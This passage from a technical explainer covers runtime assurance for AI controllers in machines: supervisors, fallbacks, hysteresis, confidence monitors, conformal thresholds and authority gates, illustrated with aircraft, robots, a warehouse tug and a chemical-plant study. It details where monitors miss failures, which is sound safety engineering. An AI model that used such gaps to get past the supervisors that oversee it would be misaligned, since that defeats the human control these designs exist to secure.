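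The altitude and geofence limits held in the fourteen test scenarios, which took five flights. In the altitude test, the pilot tried to fly through a floor of 18,700 feet and a ceiling of 22,700 feet. Throughout, *λ* stayed below 1, so the pilot always kept some control. When the pilot turned away from a limit, *λ* fell quickly and the aircraft responded normally. In the geofence test, the pilot tried for about 25 seconds to roll the aircraft towards the forbidden area. With *λ* close to 1, the aircraft kept flying parallel to the boundary. The longest test lasted ten minutes, during which the pilot repeatedly tried to break the geofence, altitude and g-force limits.

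The aircraft bobbed up and down while the pilot pushed against an altitude limit, because *λ* kept rising and falling. Giving the fallback more weight near the limit would dampen the bobbing, but the team considered it more important that the pilot keep some control there. An unmanned tug has no pilot, so its designers could give the fallback more weight.

The flights are good evidence that the method works on a full-size aircraft with a simplified model, but weaker evidence of how often it would fail. Even if the fourteen test scenarios had been independent and had all gone perfectly, the result would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 19% per scenario at 95% confidence. The unverified controller was also a human pilot, and a faulty neural network might make different mistakes.

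### Giving control back

After an intervention, the supervisor must determine when to return control to the AI component. A non-latching supervisor does so as soon as its test passes, while a latching supervisor keeps the fallback in control until a separate release condition is met, such as a fixed time passing, the system reaching a particular state or an operator giving approval.

Unlatched switching can cause chatter, in which control passes rapidly back and forth. Hobbs and colleagues simulate the car starting from rest 1.75 m from the wall, with a primary controller that always commands full throttle. A switching supervisor that decides every 0.1 s lets the car accelerate for 1.3 s and then brakes. When the car has slowed to 0.2 m/s, the test passes again, because another 0.1 s of throttle would still leave room to stop. The car accelerates for that 0.1 s and then has to brake again.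 On a real machine, chatter wears out the actuators, can disturb other equipment and would be unpleasant for passengers.

The usual remedy is hysteresis, which makes the condition for returning control stricter than the condition for taking it away. Nesti and colleagues used it on their Furuta pendulum, a rod that a motor balances upright at the end of a rotating arm. They measured danger as *x*ᵀ*Px*, which is 0 at perfect balance and 1 at the edge of the region from which the fallback is sure to recover. The fallback took over at 1, and the neural network regained control only below 0.1. When someone pushed the rod hard, the network drove it towards instability, the fallback took over and brought it close to balance, and the network then resumed. The team chose 0.1 by trial and did not report how many pushes the system survived.

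The pendulum study also treated late commands as faults. Every 2 milliseconds, the monitor checked the state and whether the network had delivered a new command. The network and the fallback ran in separate domains, so a command had to cross from one to the other within the 4-millisecond control period. The check for late commands matters because the slowest of 10,000 measured round trips took 3.976 milliseconds, less than 1% under the limit.

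Two outer zones limited their rover's speed to 1.5 and 1 m/s until it left them. In the innermost zone, the rover stopped, and a person had to acknowledge the stop before the network could drive again. When the team threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the rover triggered a stop within its 100-millisecond cycle. In another test, they doubled the network's speed commands to imitate an attack. The network steered less steadily at the higher speed, but the zones slowed the rover near the walls and it completed the course. However, the team had kept the side zones small to avoid needless stops in a corridor about 2 m wide, and they validated only the frontal zones at the rover's top speed of 3 m/s.

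The right release condition depends on why the supervisor intervened. Ground collision avoidance on the F-16 holds its manoeuvre only until the aircraft will clear the terrain. In May 2016 it saved a student pilot who had lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. A system that kept control for longer could interfere with a pilot who had regained consciousness. If the supervisor brakes the tug for a pallet, it could return control once the tug's speed has been at least 0.5 m/s below the safe limit for a full second. If it stops the tug because the planner's commands have become erratic, a person should check the planner before control is returned, because a clear aisle is no evidence that the planner is working properly again.

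A supervisor can also use a switching time in place of the usual boundary. *Recoverability, Not Invariance* (2026) certifies only the recovery mode and lets the main controller act unfiltered as long as the system can still make a certified switch to that mode. At run time, the system computes a distance and solves for a single number, the switching time. Engineers need an accurate model only for the recovery mode. This suits an AI component that keeps learning during operation, because its behaviour doesn't enter the certificate. The re-entry condition is harder to set for such a component, since a good record before an update is weak evidence of how it will behave afterwards.

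### Using a fallback that nobody has verified

All these designs assume a trustworthy fallback, but for complicated manoeuvres a verified one may not exist. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, showed how to manage without it. The supervisor always stores one complete plan that it has already found to be safe, and each cycle then runs as follows:

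1. The AI component proposes a command.
2. The unverified fallback proposes a plan that begins with this command and ends somewhere the machine can remain safe indefinitely.
3. The supervisor checks the whole plan. If the plan is safe, it replaces the stored one.
4. The machine executes the next command of the stored plan.

The machine continues with its old plan if the AI component makes a dangerous proposal, the fallback fails to find a plan, or the check takes too long. This keeps the machine safe because it starts with a safe plan, and the supervisor only ever replaces a safe plan with another safe plan. The proof holds only if the check is correct and the model includes every disturbance that can occur.

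This proof would also hold for a supervisor that rejected every new plan. Mehmood and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem, which they call transparency. It states that the supervisor lets the AI component's commands through in every cycle if those commands always leave a way to recover, the fallback always finds a safe plan when one exists, and the supervisor accepts every safe plan. The architecture also allows what the paper calls reverse switching, in which the AI component regains control as soon as a new plan passes the check, even if the supervisor rejected its previous one.

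In one simulation, twelve robots with deliberately unreliable controllers crossed a circle to reach the opposite side. The supervisor rejected ten plans, and all robots arrived. The smallest separation was 1.724 units, above the required 1.7. For a seven-robot scenario with sensor errors or disturbances, calculating all possible paths took about 2 milliseconds on a laptop.

The other case study simulated groups of F-16 aircraft flying towards one another at the same altitude. The fallback consisted of neural networks that approximate a collision avoidance table that originally took up hundreds of gigabytes.

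| Aircraft | Closest distance with the networks alone | Closest distance with Black-Box Simplex (1,500 ft required) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | collision | 1,500.5 ft |

With three and with fifteen aircraft, the architecture made an unsafe system safe. With four, both versions were safe, and the smaller distance shows that the supervisor interfered less with the direct routes.

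The aircraft simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft. If one processor simulated fifteen aircraft in turn, checking a 60-second plan would take about 16 seconds, but the controllers made a new decision every two seconds. A late check wouldn't make the aircraft unsafe, since they would follow the stored plan, but the AI component would rarely be in control. A real system would need faster code or several processors.

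For the tug, the stored plan could be to drive for one more cycle and then brake to a stop. An unverified program could propose a better plan, such as steering around a pallet, but the tug would follow it only after the supervisor had checked it. That plan may become unsafe if a person steps into the aisle after the check, so the supervisor has to allow for such movements when it checks the plan or also keep a braking plan ready.

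### When the fallback is the danger

Mehmood and colleagues' example of a safe plan for an autonomous car is to steer to the side of the road and stop. Pulling over is not always safe, as a crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 showed. A human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet (6 m).

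The engineering firm Exponent, which investigated the crash for Cruise, found that the car's software had misclassified the collision as a side impact. The car responded by moving out of traffic, which would have been reasonable after a minor bump from another car. Cruise later recalled its driverless cars to change the software so they would stay stopped after crashes of this kind.

The Cruise car had already stopped when it began the manoeuvre towards the kerb that dragged the woman underneath it. A better check of the route wouldn't have prevented this, because the whole simulated path looks safe if the state doesn't include a person under the car. Designers therefore have to specify the conditions under which a fallback may begin, and what the machine should do if it can't tell whether they hold.

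Aviation engineers use interlocks to block a protective action when the action would itself be dangerous. Hobbs and colleagues list the requirements for ground collision avoidance on the F-16 in order of priority as "do no harm", "do not interfere" and then preventing collisions. The recovery manoeuvre must not start during aerial refuelling or landing, when the aircraft is flying too slowly, or when a supporting subsystem has failed. With a faulty navigation system, for example, the manoeuvre could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it towards the ground.

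The tug needs similar rules, even though its fallback only brakes. Full braking could tip over a tall load, but the tug can't do without its brakes, so it may need a lower top speed when it carries one. After contact with anything it can't identify, the tug should stay where it is until a person has checked what it hit. But a tug that has pinned someone against a rack may have to move to free them, so the worker on the spot needs a way to release the brakes and push it back by hand.

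## Measuring how far the AI component can be trusted at this moment

Designers add confidence estimators to detect dangers that the supervisor's description of the state leaves out. An estimator can't be used to prove anything about the AI component, but it can detect signs that the component's output may be wrong in the current situation. Estimators can miss some of these errors, and which ones they miss depends on the quantity they measure.

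### What the estimators measure

Some estimators check whether the input resembles the training data. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, built one for a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. It measures four simple properties of each image, such as brightness and the amount of edges, and rejects the image if any of them is extreme compared with the training images. When the team added mild random noise, the network failed on 32% of the images, and the estimator rejected practically all the images, including those the network had handled correctly. With a moderate frosted blur, the network failed on 39%, but the estimator caught fewer than one in six of these failures, because the blur hardly changed the four properties.

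Other estimators use the network's own uncertainty. They read its confidence score, compare the answers of several slightly different copies, or check whether its internal signals resemble those it produced when it was right. Dario and colleagues also built a monitor of internal signals. On ordinary test images, it caught about as many errors as the image-property monitor, with fewer than half the false rejections. But a disturbance that misleads a network also distorts its internal signals. Under the heaviest noise, the network failed on 82% of the images, and the monitor caught fewer than 6% of these failures.

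Disagreement between sensors or models is another source of evidence. *Shared Situational Awareness using Hybrid Zonotopes with Confidence Metric* (Narri, Glunt and colleagues, 2025) uses it to locate pedestrians whom a parked vehicle hides from an approaching car. For each outside sensor, the method predicts the region where the pedestrian could be by now. The sensor's confidence is the fraction of that region that its new measurement leaves possible, and where several sensors' regions overlap, their confidences are added. The result can rank locations, but it isn't a probability. A very precise measurement in the middle of the predicted region gets a low value because it covers so little of that region. Sensors with the same fault also agree with each other.

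An estimator can also monitor the assumptions of a safety proof. On the tug, it could compare the deceleration in each stop with the guaranteed 2 m/s². A lower value means the stopping distances no longer hold, even if nothing has gone wrong yet. Such a monitor can't detect a danger that the proof doesn't cover.

The hardest case is a confident error on familiar-looking input. Suppose the forks of a parked pallet truck stick out into the aisle, just below the tug's laser beam. The scan shows an empty aisle, like thousands of scans in the training data. The planner's confidence is high, any copies of it agree, and the brakes and localisation work, so every estimator that relies on this scan gives a high value. The supervisor misses the forks too if it uses the same scanner. A second sensor, mounted low enough to detect the forks, would help more than a better estimator.

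### Whether the estimators predict failures

Researchers often test how well a monitor recognises unusual inputs, but this doesn't show whether it predicts errors. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, Hogale and Kumar, 2026) tests whether monitors predict the errors of two networks, one that maps the lanes around a car and one that plans the car's path. Each monitor's score is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen failure as riskier than a randomly chosen success, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

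For the lane map, measuring how unusual the network's internal signals were gave a score of 0.73 at best. A classifier trained on labelled errors scored 0.78 with the same kind of signals, and one given only the finished map scored 0.83. For the planner, a failure was a planned path that was on average more than 2 m from the recorded path. A classifier using the planner's internal signals scored 0.87, while one using only the car's motion, the driving command and the planned path scored 0.92. Adding the internal signals brought no statistically clear improvement in either task.

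The planner result could be partly circular, because the planned path appears both in the monitor's input and in the definition of failure. Advani and colleagues therefore repeated the test with failures that couldn't be calculated from the monitor's input, such as coming too close to other road users, and the internal signals again brought no clear improvement. A team should try a monitor of visible outputs before it builds one that depends on the network's internals. But the networks only processed recorded drives, so the study can't show how many crashes such a monitor would prevent. Even after the monitor of the finished map had rejected the riskiest 40% of frames, 23% of the rest had lane errors above the limit.

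*Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (2025) describes a monitor that can intervene while the system runs. A vision-language model, which answers questions about images, receives recent observations and a list of failure types found in the system's own logs. It predicted failures earlier and more accurately with the list than without it. In one demonstration, the monitor triggered a simpler geometric planner in time to prevent a collision. The list helps less with types of failure that are not on it.

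### Turning a score into an error rate

An estimator is calibrated if its values match observed frequencies. For example, when a calibrated estimator outputs 0.9, the AI component is right 90% of the time. Neural networks' own scores are often poorly calibrated. Conformal prediction avoids this problem by turning any measure of error into a threshold with a known error rate, whatever the distribution of the errors.

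Suppose the tug's planner also estimates how far the aisle ahead is clear. Engineers take 199 situations that they didn't use for training, measure the true distance in each, and subtract it from the estimate. A positive score means that the tug has less room than the planner estimated. For *n* scores and an error level *α*, Barber and Pananjady (2025), in *Predictive inference for time series*, give the rank of the threshold, counting from the smallest score, as

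⌈(1 − *α*)(*n* + 1)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 199 scores and a 5% error level, this is 0.95 × 200 = 190. If the 190th smallest score is 0.3 m, the tug subtracts 0.3 m from every estimate. When the planner estimates 5.4 m, the tug relies on only 5.1 m and drives at no more than 3.8 m/s.

The reasoning is short. Add the next score to the 199. If every ordering of the 200 scores is equally likely, the next one has the same chance of taking any rank from 1 to 200, so it falls within the first 190 ranks with probability 190/200. Statisticians call such scores exchangeable. With *q* for the threshold, the guarantee is

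P(next score ≤ *q*) ≥ 0.95.

This probability is an average over all the calibration sets the engineers might have collected and all the situations that might come next. For a particular set of 199 independent scores, the true rate typically differs from 95% by about 1.5 percentage points. The rate can also vary between places. If 5% of the tug's decisions occur at crossings, the estimate could stay within the threshold 97% of the time elsewhere and only 57% of the time at crossings, and the average would still be 95%.

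Even if the 95% guarantee held exactly, the tug would not be safe. It makes 36,000 decisions an hour, so a 5% error rate means 1,800 excursions an hour, when the aisle is clear for a shorter distance than the tug relies on. Most would do no harm because nothing is near, but the guarantee doesn't exclude the dangerous ones. For a stricter limit of one error in a million decisions, the rule requires at least 999,999 scores, and the tug would still have an excursion about every 28 hours.

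### Correlated data and changed conditions

The tug's scores are not exchangeable, because two scans a tenth of a second apart are nearly identical. 199 consecutive scores cover only 20 seconds, perhaps a single aisle. Barber and Pananjady studied why the method often works on time series anyway. In their simulations, coverage fell further when errors stayed correlated for longer, and less when the calibration record was longer. They also prove a bound on the loss of coverage that changes in the same way for a broad class of processes. A long record with short-lived correlations is therefore fairly safe to use. The tug's engineers could take scores from many different trips instead of one continuous recording.

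Correlation also makes it harder to tell from a bad hour whether the calibration is wrong. Zhai, Cheng and Wu (2026), in *Conformal Coverage for Time Series*, study the fraction of cases that actually fall within the threshold over a test period. For *n* calibration scores followed by *m* test cases, its standard error is approximately

*σ*·√(1/*n* + 1/*m*),

where *σ*² adds up the covariances between errors at all time lags. For independent errors, *σ*² is simply *α*(1 − *α*). With 199 scores and an hour of driving, the standard error is then 1.5 percentage points, nearly all of it due to the small calibration set. If the tug achieved 91% in that hour instead of 95%, the shortfall would be 2.6 standard errors and the engineers should suspect a problem. But if errors come in runs of ten decisions, in calibration as well as in operation, the standard error is about 4.9 points and the same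 shortfall is unremarkable. Zhai and colleagues estimate *σ* from blocks of the calibration data. For errors that stay correlated over very long periods, they show that the fluctuations may not follow a normal distribution at all, and they derive a separate test.

These results assume that the process stays the same. If the warehouse switches to a shinier wrapping film, the errors change and the old scores no longer describe them. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (Stocker, Małgorzewicz and colleagues, 2025) groups the remedies into reweighting the calibration data, updating the set of recent errors, and adjusting the target level during operation. Barber and Pananjady point out that reweighting requires knowing how the conditions have changed, which engineers usually don't. Adjusting the target can keep the long-run error rate near 5%, but it happens only after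 errors have occurred and requires the true answer, which the tug learns only once it has driven further down the aisle.

*Conformal Prediction Algorithms for Time Series Forecasting* (Sabashvili, 2026) includes a further option, which is to treat whole trajectories as the exchangeable units. The tug's engineers would record the largest error on each of 199 trips and use the 190th smallest as the threshold. If trips are exchangeable, they could then expect the error to exceed the threshold at some point on one trip an hour, at twenty trips an hour. The threshold would be much larger than 0.3 m, so the tug would drive more slowly.

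### Combining confidence values

A safety proof usually needs several assumptions to hold at once. Suppose one monitor gives a probability of 0.95 that the tug's brakes deliver 2 m/s², and another gives 0.90 that the position error is below 0.2 m. The probability that at least one assumption fails is at most 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15, so the probability that both hold is at least 0.85. If the assumptions are independent, the probability that both hold is 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855. Whether or not they are independent, it can't exceed 0.90, the probability of the less likely assumption.

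With two required assumptions, the probability that both hold lies in a narrow range, and a cautious designer can use the lower limit. The range widens as the number of assumptions grows. Ten assumptions that each hold with probability 0.95 will all hold with probability 0.60 if they are independent, but that probability could be as low as 0.50 if they are not.

*Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland et al., 2021) presents a method for estimating, during operation, the probability that a system with a neural network controller is safe. Engineers prove that the system is safe whenever certain assumptions hold, build and calibrate a monitor for each assumption, and combine the monitors' confidence values according to the logic of the proof. If the proof is right, the combined value overstates the probability of safety by no more than it overstates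 the probability that the assumptions hold.

Small errors in the monitors add up. For two monitors whose calibration errors never exceed *e*<sub>1</sub> and *e*<sub>2</sub>, a product of *x* guarantees that both assumptions hold with a probability of at least

(*x* − *e*<sub>1</sub>)(*x* − *e*<sub>2</sub>), if *x* is larger than both errors.

With errors of up to 0.05, a combined confidence of 0.90 guarantees only 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 0.72. The bound also requires the assumptions to be independent given the combined confidence.

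Ruchkin and colleagues caution that treating assumptions as independent may not be conservative if their violations share a cause. When the tug needs two assumptions to hold, multiplying their probabilities is still cautious, because a shared cause such as a wet floor makes the failures coincide and so both assumptions hold more often than the product suggests. But when the tug needs only one of two sensors to work, assuming independence can dangerously overestimate the chance that at least one does. If the sensors work with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.90, that chance is 0.995 if they fail independently, but only 0.95 if the better one never fails without the other.

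The method was tested in two simulations. In one, an underpowered car had to climb a hill within 110 steps. In the other, an underwater vehicle had to stay between 10 and 50 m from a pipeline, with a 33% chance that one of its fins would stick. Each monitor was scored on how well it predicted whether the whole system would stay safe, on the same scale from 0.5 to 1.

| Monitor | Car | Underwater vehicle |
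|---|---|---|
| First assumption alone | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Second assumption alone | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Product of the two | 0.78 | 0.82 |

The product performed better than either part, though only slightly for the underwater vehicle. The team then recalibrated the monitors with a heavier penalty for overconfidence. The underwater vehicle's product stopped overstating safety, but the car's still overstated it by up to 18 percentage points, because one of its monitors became less conservative when its confidence was above 90%. A supervisor would rely on those high values to let the AI component continue. The team suggests using such monitors as an early warning, not to make the final decision about safety.

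Dario and colleagues later combined three monitors and rejected an image if any of them flagged it. The first monitored image properties, the second monitored internal signals, and the third checked whether the aircraft was on the approach path they had designed the system for. The network made an error on 20.2% of 2,212 test images. The three monitors cut undetected errors to 10.5% of all images, but needlessly rejected 31.1% of all images.

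The halving is less impressive than it sounds, because the monitors together rejected 41% of the images, and rejecting that many at random would have left undetected errors on 12%. Among the images they accepted, the error rate fell only from 20.2% to 17.7%. The monitor of internal signals, used alone, rejected only 11% of the images and had an error rate of 18.1% on the rest. Dario and colleagues conclude that such monitors reject too many good images for use in safety-critical systems.

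### The taxiing demonstration

Collins Aerospace demonstrated a set of monitors on an aircraft that steers itself along a taxiway or runway. A neural network estimates from camera images how far the aircraft is from the centreline. Three monitors estimate the same distance by conventional means:

- The GPS monitor adds up the measured velocity over time and is normally the preferred source.
- The computer vision monitor detects the painted line. It takes over if GPS is unavailable or less accurate, and it also corrects the GPS position.
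- The inertial monitor adds up accelerations from the best earlier estimate, for times when neither of the others works.

A selector uses the monitor with the highest confidence. A second program then commands normal speed, slow or halt, based on the aircraft's current position and predicted stopping point. The team generated both programs from formal specifications, along with proofs that the programs meet those specifications. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates, which avoids some needless stops on the runway.

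The team deliberately trained the network badly to trigger the monitors. One version learned only from morning images and then had to steer at four in the afternoon, and another learned only from afternoon images and had to steer at noon. In both cases the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. The company's presentation gives no counts of runs, missed failures or needless stops, so the demonstration shows that the design can work but not how reliably.

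A fourth monitor checked whether the camera images resembled the training data. The team used it to let the aircraft recover after a temporary slowdown or halt, but based the safety decision on measured positions. This division is sensible because a wrong confidence value then can't prevent the system from detecting a departure from the centreline. However, the position monitors are not fully independent. The vision monitor corrects the GPS position and may supply the inertial monitor's starting point, so an error caused by worn paint could spread to all three.

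*Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components* (He, Schumann and Yu) describes monitoring a similar taxiing network with rules about time. One rule triggers an alarm only if a large heading error lasts more than ten seconds, since the steering corrects brief errors by itself. The tug can't wait that long, because at top speed it covers 40 m in that time. Even a rule that waits for three bad decisions in a row delays the reaction by 0.2 s, or another 0.8 m of travel.

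### Choosing the threshold

With a calibrated estimator, the threshold follows directly from the costs. If a needless stop costs *C*<sub>s</sub>, a missed failure costs *C*<sub>m</sub> and the probability of failure is *p*, stopping is cheaper when

*p* > *C*<sub>s</sub>/(*C*<sub>s</sub> + *C*<sub>m</sub>).

Suppose a needless stop of the tug costs $4 in lost time and a missed failure costs $2,000 in damaged goods. The tug should then stop whenever the probability of failure exceeds 0.2%, which means whenever confidence is below 99.8%. Few estimators are accurate enough at that end of the scale for anyone to apply the formula directly. It is safer to count what would have happened at each threshold:

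1. Define a failure by its effect on the whole tug, and count only those that the supervisor would let through. Leave injuries out of the sum, because the supervisor has to protect people whatever the confidence value is.
2. Estimate the cost of a missed failure and of a needless stop. Include the harm that stopping can do, such as blocking an exit.
3. Record trips under the conditions in which the tug will work and mark every failure. Set some complete trips aside for a final test. Splitting single decisions at random would put nearly identical scans in both groups.
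4. For each candidate threshold, count the missed failures and needless stops and add up their cost.
5. Compare the cheapest threshold with never stopping and with not using the planner at all, then check it on the trips set aside.

Teams easily forget the comparison in the fifth step. With the runway figures, if a missed error is more than about 4.7 times as harmful as a needless rejection, rejecting every image does less harm overall than using any of the monitor combinations that Dario and colleagues tested.

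For the tug, 1,000 recorded trips might give these counts:

| Stop if the score is below | Missed failures | Needless stops | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| never stop | 20 | 0 | $40,000 |
| 0.5 | 12 | 50 | $24,200 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 600 | $12,400 |
| 0.9 | 3 | 1,500 | $12,000 |
| 0.95 | 2 | 4,000 | $20,000 |

Lower scores should generally mean more failures, but the scores don't have to be probabilities for this purpose. A threshold of 0.9 costs the least, but its advantage over 0.8 depends on two failures in 1,000 trips and disappears if a missed failure costs less than $1,800. Another 1,000 trips could easily make 0.8 cheaper, so the team should record more trips before it accepts 900 extra stops.

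## Deciding in which states the AI may act

The supervisor checks commands one at a time, while a gate sets how much the AI component may do based on the condition of the whole system. The supervisor still checks every command the gate lets through but has to step in less often. A gate can also react to problems that the supervisor's model of the machine leaves out, such as low confidence or an operator who isn't at the desk.

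### Conditions and levels of authority

A gate can grant the AI component one of four levels of authority. When the component is excluded, the fallback or a person controls the machine. At the advise-only level, it shows its proposals to a person but can't send commands to the actuators. At the third level, it may act within limits, for example below a certain speed. At the fourth, it may act freely, though still under the supervisor.

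Designers set the highest level that each condition permits. For the tug, the conditions might look like this:

| Condition | Example | What the gate then allows |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the edge of the safe set | 1.6 m to spare | steering but no acceleration |
| Operating conditions | a load heavier than the brake tests covered | nothing until someone lightens the load |
| Sensors | no new scan for two cycles | nothing, and the fallback brakes |
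| Fallback | the brakes fail their test before the shift | nothing, and the tug stays parked |
| Confidence | a score below the chosen threshold | one level less than otherwise |
| A person's readiness | the remote operator hasn't answered | no manoeuvre that needs approval |

The gate takes the lowest level that any condition permits, then subtracts one level if confidence is low. Averaging the conditions would be a mistake, because a high confidence score could then make up for a short distance. Under this rule, confidence can only reduce authority. If the estimator sticks at its highest value, the tug is as safe as one without an estimator, provided nobody has shortened the distances because the tug has one.

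Excluding the AI component helps only if whatever takes over works. Suppose the stops during a shift show that the brakes deliver 1.5 m/s² instead of 2 m/s². The gate should then also recalculate the distances. The tug needs 6.7 m to stop from top speed, so at 7 m from an obstacle it has 0.3 m to spare instead of 1.6 m.

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) proposes a similar scheme for software agents that trade or carry out other tasks. A person or organisation sets a ceiling on what the agent may do. The agent's authority shrinks when the evidence supporting it weakens and recovers, up to that ceiling, when new evidence arrives. The scheme distinguishes between whether evidence is valid and whether it applies to the present situation. For example, a brake test on a dry floor remains valid when the floor is wet, but it no longer justifies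 driving at 4 m/s. Authority can therefore change even if the AI component stays the same.

Authority can also change while a command is on its way. In Shajari's example, the system approves a trading order under version 41 of the agent's authority and puts it in a queue. Before the order goes out, new evidence lowers the agent's trading limit and the version becomes 42. The final checkpoint, which orders must pass to reach the market, rejects the old order, and it then needs a new approval. The tug likewise needs to reject a command to accelerate if the planner issued it just before the gate withdrew permission. Shajari tested the scheme only in software, on trading with a simulated broker. The tests show that the program follows its own rules, but they don't measure whether the scheme reduces the harm agents do.

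### The tug's gate

The tug's margin is its distance from the nearest obstacle minus the 5.4 m it needs to stop from 4 m/s. Nobody rides on the tug to receive advice, so its gate has no advise-only level.

| Margin | Distance | Normal confidence | Low confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m or more | 7.4 m or more | the planner drives | the planner steers but may not accelerate |
| between 0 and 2 m | 5.4 to 7.4 m | the planner steers but may not accelerate | the fallback brakes |
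| 0 or less | 5.4 m or less | the fallback brakes | the fallback brakes |

After losing authority, the planner drives again only when the margin has been at least 3 m and confidence has been normal for 2 continuous seconds.

Suppose the tug approaches a pallet at a constant 4 m/s. When it is 10 m away, the margin is 4.6 m and the planner drives. After 0.65 s the tug is 7.4 m away, and from there the planner may no longer accelerate. At 7 m the margin is 1.6 m, so the planner can still steer around the pallet if there is room. The margin reaches zero at 5.4 m, 1.15 s after the start, and the fallback brakes. The 5.4 m allows for the position error and for a delay of up to one decision before the gate reacts.

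The middle level made no difference to the speed in this approach, since the tug was already at its top speed. If that level also required gentle braking, at 1 m/s² from 7.4 m onwards, the tug would slow to 3.5 m/s by 5.4 m. It needs only 4.2 m to stop from that speed, so the fallback could wait longer before braking, and might not have to brake at all if the planner finds a way around.

The condition for returning authority is stricter than the condition for withdrawing it, partly to prevent chatter, as with the supervisor's hysteresis. If the tug follows a slower vehicle at 7.4 m, position error makes the readings vary between 7.2 and 7.6 m. The extra metre required to return authority is more than twice that range, so this variation alone can't switch authority back and forth.

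Withdrawing authority needlessly wastes a few seconds, whereas returning it too early can cause a collision. Suppose one scan in a hundred misses the pallet. If a single clear reading were enough to return authority, the planner would wrongly regain control about every ten seconds. If two seconds of clear readings were required, the scanner would have to miss the pallet twenty times in a row, which would practically never happen by chance if the misses were independent. But misses often have a lasting cause, such as shiny film around the pallet, and then the wait protects less than this calculation suggests. A margin of 3 m also satisfies the supervisor's release rule, because the highest safe speed at 8.4 m is above 5 m/s, more than 1 m/s faster than the tug can go.

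This table suits long, open aisles, but using it everywhere would keep the tug more than 5 m from every loading bay. Near the bays, the gate can instead subtract the stopping distance for a lower speed (0.75 m at 1 m/s), as long as the supervisor enforces that speed. The gate also needs a way to let a tug move again after it has stopped in front of a pallet that nobody moves, because the margin will never reach 3 m while both stay still.

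### Steps or a gradual transition

Heydari Shahna, Mustalahti and Mattila (2026), in *Robust Vision-based Goal-Reaching Control for Mobile Robots Using a Hierarchical Learning Framework*, built a gate with steps for a 6,000 kg off-road robot. A learned planner drives the robot from goal to goal, using cameras to determine its position. The supervisor draws a circle around the midpoint between the start and the goal. The circle's radius *O* is half the distance between them plus a safety offset, and *E* is the robot's current distance from the midpoint. Every 0.05 s the supervisor selects one of four modes:

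| Mode | When it applies | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Run | *E*/*O* is below 0.85 | the planner drives |
| Warning | *E*/*O* is 0.85 or more | the planner drives at reduced speed |
| Brake | the robot is within 0.10 m of the circle, or localisation fails | the robot slows to a stop |
| Safe-return | after braking | the robot drives to a fixed inspection site |

Localisation counts as failed if the measured position jumps by more than 0.10 m, the heading jumps by more than 0.10 radians (about 6°), or the signal is missing for more than half a second. The supervisor latches after a failure, so the robot doesn't resume its task by itself.

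Heydari Shahna and colleagues prove that the robot can't cross the last 0.10 m between two checks, since at the planner's top speed of 0.25 m/s it moves only 0.0125 m in that time. But with its braking limit of 0.10 m/s², the robot needs 0.31 m to stop from that speed, about three times the distance available. It can stop within 0.10 m only from 0.14 m/s or less, so safety at the circle depends on how much the Warning mode has already slowed it, and they give no figure for that.

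The tests included one injected localisation fault on asphalt and one on loose soil. Both times the supervisor stopped the task and the robot returned to the inspection site. Two faults in an area without obstacles show that the sequence works, but not how reliably. The robot finds its way back using the same cameras whose fault triggered the return. This worked with the injected faults, but a lasting error in the measured position could lead the robot to the wrong place.

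The AI can also lose authority gradually. *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* explains that some systems tolerate sudden changes badly. For example, a pacemaker that jumps from 65 to 120 beats a minute could make the patient dizzy. In the paper's experiment, a small remote-controlled car followed a blend of commands from a neural network and a conventional lane-following program. The weights changed in small steps as the car moved from safe towards unsafe states. The car left the track 60% less often than with the network alone and drove faster, at 0.4 m/s.

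A program trained by reinforcement learning chose those weights, so the gate is itself a learned component. The team therefore recommends the method only for limits that a system may occasionally break with some penalty, such as staying on a toy track, and not for limits such as avoiding collisions with people.

Steps are the better choice for the tug because a tester can try all six combinations of margin and confidence in the table, and every transition between them. A gradual scale would make the ride smoother, but it would allow unlimited mixtures, so the team would need a proof covering all of them. If smoothness matters, designers can keep the steps and limit how quickly the speed may change within the middle level.

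### Excluding the AI from abnormal states, or calling it only there

The tug's gate follows the common policy of letting the AI component work in normal conditions and excluding it when something goes wrong. Engineers know the normal states best and have the most data about them, and a learned component is most likely to fail in unfamiliar states. The opposite policy leaves normal operation to conventional control and uses the AI component only when that control can no longer handle the situation.

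Alhazmi (2026) argues for the second policy in *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes*. Conventional controllers already run a chemical plant well in normal conditions. Outside those conditions, the automatic responses are alarms and, at the last moment, a forced shutdown called a trip. A shutdown loses production and leads to a restart, and process accidents are concentrated in shutdowns and startups. Until now, the operator has had to handle the situation before the trip.

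The study used the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulation of a chemical plant. A program queried a reasoning model (a language model that works through intermediate steps before it answers) whenever a new alarm sounded and also every two hours, up to a total of twelve times per run. The model received a summary of alarms, trends and the time left before each limit was reached. It could change setpoints (the values that the basic controllers aim for), switch on two protective functions that engineers had built beforehand, start an approved procedure, do nothing or order a shutdown. It could not move valves directly.

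A validator compared each proposal with fixed limits. For changes to setpoints or configuration, it also simulated six hours of operation with and without the change. An accepted action took effect three simulated minutes later.

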